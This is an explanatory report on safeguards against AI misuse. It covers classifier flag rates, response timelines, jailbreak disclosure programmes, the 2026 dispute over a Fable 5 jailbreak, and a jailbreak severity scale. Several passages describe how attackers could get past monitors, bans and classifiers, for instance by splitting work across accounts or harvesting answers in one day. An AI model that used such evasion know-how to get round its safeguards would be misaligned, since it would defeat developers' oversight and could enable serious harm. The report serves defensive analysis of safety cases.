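False alarms create a lot of work. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the published rates, self-assessment would flag about 780 of the harmful ones and 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms.

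Looking at accounts instead of single conversations helps distinguish misuse from false alarms. Someone who has 100 harmful conversations will get about 78 flags, while a typical innocent user with 100 conversations will get one. Anthropic groups the flags every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. This works well against a customer with thousands of violations, but badly against an attacker who needs only one answer or divides the work among many accounts. The safety team will also keep seeing innocent researchers whose work resembles misuse.

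A flag also protects nobody until a person acts on it. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether referring an action to a human counted as stopping it. A developer that counts flags as successes in its safety case therefore needs evidence that reviewers act on them in time.

### Three policies for responding

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer follows three policies. It tests the model and its safeguards first, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It then keeps testing for as long as the model is available. If it predicts from the test results that risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

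The month is an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's cautious estimate of the time it will need. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at random times and, at some point, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. Risk then rises gradually, because a novice still needs time to turn answers into a weapon. With their example settings, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears and later levels off.

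A developer who needs one month to respond would therefore have two months to notice the jailbreak. If the developer took three months to notice, the risk would already be at the threshold when the response began.

The three months come from the chosen settings and will not suit every threat. In the earlier invented example, where ten people a year attempt an attack, an attacker using the unguarded model reaches a 2% chance of success in 20 days. A published universal jailbreak would therefore bring the risk close to its new level in about 20 days, before the grace period ended.

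The same example gives a rough price for delay. A universal jailbreak raises the uplift from 0.018 to 0.198 successful attacks a year. If we cautiously assume that the risk jumps immediately, the extra harm is

$$0.18 \times \frac{\text{days until the repair}}{365}.$$

A jailbreak that is repaired within a day adds 0.0005 expected successes. One that takes 30 days to repair adds 0.015, which nearly doubles the uplift for the year, and one that nobody notices for a year adds 0.18. Cutting the repair time from a month to a day is useful, but makes little difference if the jailbreak has already been in use for ten months.

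Two of the simulation's assumptions also look optimistic. One is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start, although a widely publicised one might attract more. The other is that an attacker's progress from any point depends only on their current chance of success and the model available at the time. This leaves out an attacker who collects all 60 answers on the first day, saves them and keeps using them after the developer has fixed the vulnerability. That attacker could no longer ask the model what went wrong in the laboratory, which may matter a great deal.

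### Harms that are too quick

A month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Some cyberattacks are probably that quick. A model that can find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step could do much of the damage in one session, before anyone reviews a flag. A response also comes too late for harms that need only one or two answers. The same is true if someone steals the model's weights, because the developer cannot restrict access to a copy it does not control.

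For these harms, protection has to be in place before the jailbreak appears. A developer can offer the most dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, or delay release until likely targets have repaired their software. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure as a measure outside the developer's system. In their uplift model, such measures reduce the damage or the chance of success instead of lengthening the time needed to get past the safeguards.

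Outside measures may also be among the most independent layers. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA looks at the sequence somebody wants to buy, so a prompt that fools a chatbot's classifier doesn't fool the screening. But the developer doesn't control how well that company screens, and the safety case would need evidence about it.

### Patches, bans and identity checks

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every day on newly found jailbreaks. The developer learns of these from the output classifier's detections, internet posts and people who report them for a reward. A jailbreak that none of these sources reveals stays unpatched, however quickly the developer patches the others.

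A user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and then a ban. If the incidents are serious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

Bans mainly affect people searching for a jailbreak, because a search produces many refusals. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum may never trigger a refusal. The bans also rely on the classifier's flags, so they fail in many of the same cases as the classifier. A developer who multiplies its classifier's miss rate by its ban system's miss rate would count much of the same protection twice.

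Identity checks are more plausibly independent of the classifier, since they examine a person's documents rather than their prompts. They also make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. But they do little to stop someone with a clean record and a plausible job. The Next Web reports that, in Anthropic's own view, a threat actor could probably have got a job before April 2026 at one of the vendors that supplied its contractors.

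### Getting jailbreaks reported

The response policies depend on outsiders as well as the paid red team. Anthropic's voluntary commitments include bounty programmes for weaknesses in its classifiers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the system as a whole discourages reports. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes.

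Barton-Cooper tried one of the alternatives in October 2025, when he emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Even a developer with a fast patching team could leave a jailbreak unpatched if the report never reached that team.

The bounty programmes that exist for biological and chemical jailbreaks require researchers to be accepted and to sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after it has been fixed. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers instead publish jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can see them as soon as the developer does.

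Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. This is a problem for a safety case that requires costly action after a serious report, because the developer can keep the model available and the safety case intact by grading a jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging a report at all, because a written record could help someone prove negligence.

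Anthropic has a more open channel for cybersecurity. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through its HackerOne programme without signing a confidentiality agreement, and is free to report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these submissions, so the channel may not attract people who could sell what they find.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their work once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and coordinate publication. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but also has a professional interest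 in more outside testing.

The comparison with software is imperfect because a software patch often removes a specific flaw, while retraining a classifier may stop one jailbreak and leave close variants working. Publishing even a general description after the repair could therefore help attackers. A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and states would want to steal. These risks are reasons for longer embargoes and strict security, but a reporting channel is still worth having, because without one the developer is more likely to learn about a jailbreak only after it has caused harm.

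### What monitoring can show about failures it cannot see

If a developer's monitors find no misuse, there may be none, or the monitors may be poor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could be because those models' stronger safeguards work, because attackers hid better when using them, or because attackers had little time to use them, since Fable 5 came out only in June.

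Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would catch a common failure but not a rare one. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no misuse, up to 0.1% of unflagged conversations could still be harmful. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that is up to 10,000 a day.

Planted tests are more efficient. Red-teamers send known harmful requests through the live service without warning the monitoring team, and the developer counts how many are flagged. If 300 independent tests are all flagged, the miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. Planted tests also check whether the classifiers are set up correctly in the live service. A single test in the contractors' system could have revealed that the classifiers were neither blocking nor logging.

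Developers can also search old conversations with a better model. After finding the contractor gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That makes a disaster during the gap quite unlikely, though the search could find only misuse that Sonnet 5 recognises.

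A second search requires stored conversations, and some business customers do not let Anthropic keep any. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. The system entered public testing in November 2026. Until such a system covers these customers, the safety case has to treat their traffic separately, because evidence from monitored users may not apply to them.

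The best check on a monitor comes from cases that other people discover, because that sample doesn't depend on the developer's own classifiers. If police and victims report ten cases of misuse to a developer, and its monitors had already flagged seven, the monitors caught about 70% of the cases that came to light. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, and misuse that comes to light may be easier to detect than the rest.

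These checks determine how much a month without an alarm should reassure the developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has a private universal jailbreak. If its monitors would detect the jailbreak's use 60% of the time, a month without an alarm lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would detect it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 4.5%. Each further month without an alarm provides less reassurance than the last, as does each repeated red-team test.

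## When does a newly found jailbreak defeat the case?

Eventually someone outside the company will report a jailbreak, and the developer will have to decide whether the safety case already allowed for it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this so sharply that Claude Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers meant to block dangerous help with cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

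Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies also called. Early the next afternoon, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that they did not describe. A few hours later the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the controls as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The government lifted them on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

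### What each side argued

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, giving the administration's account. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In his view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials said the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details.

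Anthropic's earlier decisions support the government's concern. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged the model without its safeguards too great a cyber risk for public release. If people can easily get past those safeguards, the risk Anthropic identified returns.

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak unlocked nothing of the kind. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and says that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that the request was within the safety margin.

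In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts and also disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak should lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It said that the same standard would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. According to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix one jailbreak or withdraw the model, which is a much smaller demand than a model with no jailbreaks. But if any jailbreak is a reason to withdraw a model until the developer fixes it, a developer can keep its model available only while nobody finds one.

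Many outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had made defensive requests and received defensive help, so they had not bypassed a guardrail. In her view, removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

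Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good at it. The letter is weaker support than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper and acknowledged that her colleagues had not. The letter therefore reflects their general views on AI and security. For the technical facts, the public had to rely on Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen to read the paper.

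The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence them, the order is a poor guide to how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government acts.

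### Which claims the jailbreak refuted

At launch, Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody eventually would. Its safeguards were meant to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow and make universal ones very expensive, and its monitoring was meant to catch successful attacks quickly. Anthropic said these measures together brought the risk from Fable 5 to a level comparable with that of models already in use.

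Whether Amazon's finding refutes a claim depends on the claim and on whose description of the finding is correct:

| Claim | If the technique unlocks only routine work | If it unlocks everything Mythos can do |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak exists | Refuted | Refuted |
| No universal jailbreak exists | Stands | Refuted for cyberattacks |
| A universal jailbreak is very expensive to find | Stands | Refuted if Amazon found it cheaply |
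| The safeguards keep added harm low | Stands | Probably refuted |

Anthropic never made the first claim. The other three depend on how much the technique unlocks, which Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly establishes.

Suppose a test contains ten software flaws that Haiku 4.5 can find. Someone who uses the technique on Fable 5 will find all ten whether it unlocks only routine work or everything, so the test is too easy to tell the two apart. A better test would use ten flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. With the technique, Fable 5 should find almost none of them if Anthropic is right and almost all of them if officials are. Anthropic has access to all the models needed, but its account of the episode doesn't mention such a test.

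Amazon's report looked like a defeater, direct evidence against the claim that Fable 5 adds little harm. Anthropic's comparison undercuts that evidence, because results that any current model can reproduce aren't evidence of added harm. But undercutting evidence of a danger doesn't prove the danger is absent, and the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case.

The argument from the safety margin is also less tidy than it looks. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block, in four categories:

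- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction as its safety margin.
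- Benign uses include debugging and repairing simple or known flaws.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the last two categories. The exploit demonstration is harder to place. Anthropic called it routine defensive work, and Moussouris described scripts for testing whether a repair had worked. But code that proves a flaw is exploitable can also be the start of an attack, and the list puts writing exploits in the high-risk category, with no exception for exploits that other models could write. A strict reader could therefore say that the jailbreak went slightly past the margin. The claims about universal jailbreaks and added harm would still hold under that reading, since even Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic had published the list before the release, officials could at least have checked the finding against it in June.

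A minor jailbreak should hardly change anyone's confidence in a safety case that predicted minor jailbreaks. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards are seriously inadequate. If the chance that someone finds a minor jailbreak in the first week is 90% with adequate safeguards and 99% with inadequate ones, finding one should raise the assessor's estimate only to about 11%. A jailbreak that unlocked everything should raise the estimate from 10% to about 77%, if the chance of someone finding one that week was 1% with adequate safeguards and 30% with inadequate ones.

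Another finding, which Anthropic had disclosed itself, may matter more for the claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes. According to CNAS, the model card for Fable 5 reports that the British AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably counted this one as narrower. But someone told only that there was no universal jailbreak would probably not guess that skilled testers had got this far in a few days.

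### What the repair achieved

While talks with the government continued, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

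The second part of that statement matters because 99% alone wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. The figure also covers only one technique. FAR.AI's July test, which found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 variants, is better evidence about the redeployed model's resistance to other known techniques, but it can't show how the June version would have performed.

The repaired classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defenders do this work every day. She argued that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign models and models with public weights. She also expected other American developers to make their own guardrails oversensitive to avoid similar controls.

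If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful and hardly any safer, because it blocks work that people can do with Haiku 4.5. The classifier improves safety substantially only if officials were right that the technique led to something worse. In that case, a classifier aimed at one behaviour might leave other routes to the same abilities open. A developer under pressure can easily confuse blocking the reported jailbreak with restoring the safety case, which doesn't need restoring if it never depended on blocking that jailbreak.

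The government's own AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong", which implies that government testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had just treated as inadequate. But the wording of Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* makes clear that the public knows of this verdict only through Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety adds that administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

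"Extraordinarily strong" is also too vague to support a particular claim, since it gives no indication of how long CAISI's testers tried, what they counted as success or which attackers they had in mind. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but in its announcement Anthropic attributes only the general verdict to CAISI.

### Anthropic's severity scale

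Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it began to draft one, and in early July it published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points:

| Axis | What gives a high score | What gives a low score or zero |
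|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | Attackers can already get the same from existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort or skill to produce a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
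| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble in the real world. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4), and a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials (CJS-0).

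Adding the scores makes more sense than it may seem to. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Write $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ for the four scores. If every extra point multiplies the danger by the same factor $k$, then

$$\text{danger} \propto k^{\,g+b+w+d},$$

so adding points amounts to multiplying the factors that make a jailbreak dangerous. It also explains why a zero for capability gain needs its own rule. In this formula a zero multiplies the danger by one, whereas a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should add no danger at all.

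The formula gives all four axes equal weight, which is harder to defend. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first gives its user expert-level results with severe consequences, while the second is minor on every axis.

Anthropic addresses this by treating the total as a minimum, so an assessor may raise the final level above it but may not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a combination with other open jailbreaks that makes the overall risk much worse. The rule prevents a developer from arguing down a high score, but it doesn't limit the judgements that go into the score. A developer can still end the process by scoring capability gain as zero.

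Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today the same behaviour would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the jailbreak would gain an attacker nothing.

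This seems to conflict with the rule that scores cannot fall. The two are consistent if the rule applies only within a single assessment, and each new assessment uses the tools available on its own date. But then a developer could get a lower score by delaying its assessment while competitors release models that can do the same thing. Using the tools available on the day someone reported the jailbreak would remove the incentive to delay.

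Measuring against other models can also let safeguards weaken gradually, because each developer can point out that its competitors' models already give the same help. If all of them relax their safeguards a little on those grounds, every jailbreak will still show a small capability gain while the help available to attackers keeps growing. The axis measures only what one jailbreak adds, so somebody else has to track the total.

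### Can the developer's own scale settle the dispute?

Even using the same scale, the two sides would give Amazon's finding opposite ratings, because they disagree about what the technique unlocks. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the technique gave access to everything Mythos can do, it would score near the maximum for capability gain and breadth, and its simplicity would add points for ease of weaponization. The rating might then be high or critical.

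The scale still helps show where they disagree. Much of the press coverage is about Anthropic's attitude or whether the company was hard to reach, and none of the four axes covers those questions. A mediator using the scale would soon arrive at the test of hard flaws that only Mythos can find.

A sceptic could fairly complain that Anthropic wrote the rules after the event, and that the axis that can end the scoring by itself is the one Anthropic had used in its own defence. But the emphasis on what attackers gain predates the dispute, since the uplift models in safety cases already measured it. Officials seem to accept this emphasis too. One told Axios that the administration doesn't regard other models as national security threats because they don't surpass the bar Mythos set.

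CNAS also proposed four axes on June 26, four days before Anthropic outlined its version. Universality, unlocks and diffusion largely correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, describes whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth. It should probably have one for cyberattacks, because a model that keeps working on its own can do far more damage than one that answers a single question.

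The main difference is over who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it against models from across the industry and then judge its severity. Resilient Cyber likewise warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have a credibility problem, and would prefer an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, to host it. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, so he isn't neutral on this question.

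He also sees a warning in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's draft. Research he cites found that choosing which flaws to repair by severity score alone is no better than choosing at random, and the US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what an attacker could reach through it. A jailbreak would get the same CJS rating on a customer-service chatbot as on a model that can operate a company's live systems, although the second case is far more dangerous.

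*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's earlier draft. The system belongs to several companies rather than one, but it would still rate their own models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies also plan to set up an AI safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

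Even a good scale run by a trusted body would have come too late on June 12, because officials made their decision within a day and proper testing takes longer. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, which leaves open what happens before then. Let $q$ be the chance that a jailbreak is as serious as its critics say, $H$ the harm expected during the days needed to check if they are right, and $S$ the cost of suspending the model for those days. Suspension is worthwhile if

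$$qH > S.$$

Officials could therefore have had good reason to suspend Fable 5 even if they thought the jailbreak was probably minor, provided $H$ was large enough. Anthropic could also have been right that its safety case was sound. The argument for a suspension weakens as evidence comes in, and would have weakened considerably once government testers saw Haiku 4.5 reproduce Amazon's results.

A developer can prepare for this by including a test for new jailbreaks in the safety case before release, along with a plan for access during the test. The test would use a secret set of flaws that named comparison models cannot find, and the safety case would state how many successes would defeat it. For Fable 5, the developer could have sent all security-related requests to the weaker model for a few days. That would have interrupted a lot of ordinary programming, but far less than withdrawing the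 model from everyone for 19 days did.

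## How do AI developers and regulators use these arguments today?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with misuse classifiers and published its reasons for thinking they were good enough. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) was the first detailed argument of this kind from a developer. The report treated the model as possibly dangerous and argued that safeguards made it fit for release. Developers have since released far more capable models, and their published documents differ widely in what they claim and how much a reader can check.

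### Anthropic's argument of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required a higher level of protection, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

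The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took a moderate reading of that phrase, under which it would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter readings, under which safeguards would have to cover every route or work 100% of the time, because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. It also set no threshold for expected harm, because it saw no solid real-world statistics for calculating one.

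The resulting claim is mainly about cost. When Anthropic wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The company argued that its classifiers had made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, and that it could repair the classifiers quickly when somebody did find one. Before release it ran these automated tests:

| Test material | Share that the new classifiers blocked |
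|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to weapons | 64.6% |
| A public test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal trial of attack planning | 100% |
| 10,000 prompts that apply known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |

The two low figures are less worrying than they look, because the public tests deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions. The 99.7% is harder to interpret. The 10,000 prompts were versions of about 25 questions, and about 30 prompts got through. Those 30 could have come from 30 different techniques, none of them close to universal, or 25 of them could have come from a single technique that worked on every question. Anthropic didn't publish the breakdown, so the classifier could be very strong or have a serious weakness.

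The classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of the bug-bounty attacks, and the new classifiers missed only a quarter as many. But the people who wrote those attacks were targeting an earlier system, and nobody had yet had much time to adapt to the new one.

Anthropic relied heavily on its public challenge for evidence about human attackers. The four people who answered all eight questions each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers in the challenge were larger and refused more harmless requests than the ones it deployed, so the deployed ones might be easier to beat.

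Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Successful participants got about 69% of the detail that an unguarded model gives, based on the sum of the average scores for the eight questions. This is weak evidence, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one question, their answers had slightly more detail than the unguarded model's.

The evidence on repairs is better. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. On the later half, the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although deploying a new classifier could take days. Splitting by date is a sensible way to imitate future attacks, but the later attackers weren't responding to the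 repaired classifier. The repair also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

### One day in five

The most useful part of Anthropic's argument is its forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. This may surprise readers who took "robust" to mean that such jailbreaks would almost never exist.

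If an attacker makes progress only on days when a jailbreak is available, the safeguards would remove 80% to 90% of the uplift. In the earlier invented example, the number of successful attacks the model adds each year would fall from 0.198 without safeguards to between 0.02 and 0.04. But an attacker who prepares 60 questions in advance could ask them all in one day once a jailbreak is available, and the safeguards would then achieve very little.

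How people would use the model determines which of these is closer to the truth. Anthropic assumed that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, because each failure in the laboratory raises new questions. It consulted experts before making that assumption and thought the assumption was highly likely to cover most of the risk, but it acknowledged that someone might get a good plan from the model in a short time and carry it out alone. Its safety case is considerably weaker against such a person.

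Anthropic considered six other ways an attacker might get help from the model: finding a private jailbreak, buying one, exploiting a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers, stealing the weights, using a copy someone else had stolen, or piecing an answer together from innocent-looking questions. It called each unlikely but gave no probabilities. If "unlikely" meant a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening could be as high as 30%.

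The argument about bought jailbreaks depends partly on the bug bounty, which had a top reward of \$26,000. Clymer and colleagues' novice, with a budget just under \$30,000, could outbid that, and a seller could sell the same jailbreak to several buyers. Anthropic promised to watch for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, and later raised the top reward.

A classifier can also fail because it is not running. Anthropic treated any period in which its output classifiers were down and harmful requests got answers as similar to, but worse than, a period with a public universal jailbreak. It expected such outages to be rare. The contractor lapse it disclosed in August 2026 was roughly this kind of failure.

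Two of the policy's requirements are directly relevant to failures that nobody has listed. The first was a "compelling case" that Anthropic had sufficiently mapped out the threats, a claim of completeness that every classifier's safety case has to make. Outsiders could not check this claim because Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal. The second was to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. Anthropic listed what it would monitor, including leaked credentials, black markets and gaps in the classifiers' coverage, and promised that its Responsible Scaling Officer would act within 30 days of learning about a material change. But the list includes no numerical thresholds for action, so the one-day-in-five forecast is the closest thing to a test that the argument could fail.

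### What has replaced it

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which dropped the commitment to stop if the required safeguards weren't ready. The company now relies more on the risk reports it publishes every few months, which assess the overall danger that remains from its models after safeguards.

This replaces Anthropic's claim about jailbreaks with a broader claim about harm, which is much harder to refute. If universal jailbreaks had been public on half the days in 2025, anyone could have seen that the old forecast was wrong. The February 2026 risk report rated the danger from novices "very low", and no comparable observation would show that it is really "low".

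Anthropic's launch argument for Fable 5 compared the model's risk with that of models already in use. A relative claim like this is easier to support because a developer can run the same tests on the old and new models. But it depends on how safe the older models are, and the accepted risk can gradually increase.

Using a fixed baseline is one way to prevent a competitor's careless release from making a developer's own model look safer. In its 2025 argument, Anthropic measured added harm against a world in which attackers had only the kinds of tools available in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares novices who have a model with novices who have the tools of 2021.

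### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two capability levels. A model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before OpenAI deploys it, and a "Critical" model needs them even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds a Safeguards Report, which the group reads alongside the capability results when it assesses residual risk.

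OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The Frontier Governance Framework is closer to a safety case than the Preparedness Framework is. It defines severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if its residual risk is above acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

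A safety-case engineer would call those conditions defeaters, and it's encouraging that OpenAI commits to writing them down. But the framework doesn't define "acceptable". It gives no probability for the 50-death incident, so two people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether OpenAI had met its own standard. The framework does require "safety margins", but these are unrelated to a classifier's safety margin. They are allowances for uncertainty, such as treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when OpenAI can't rule it out.

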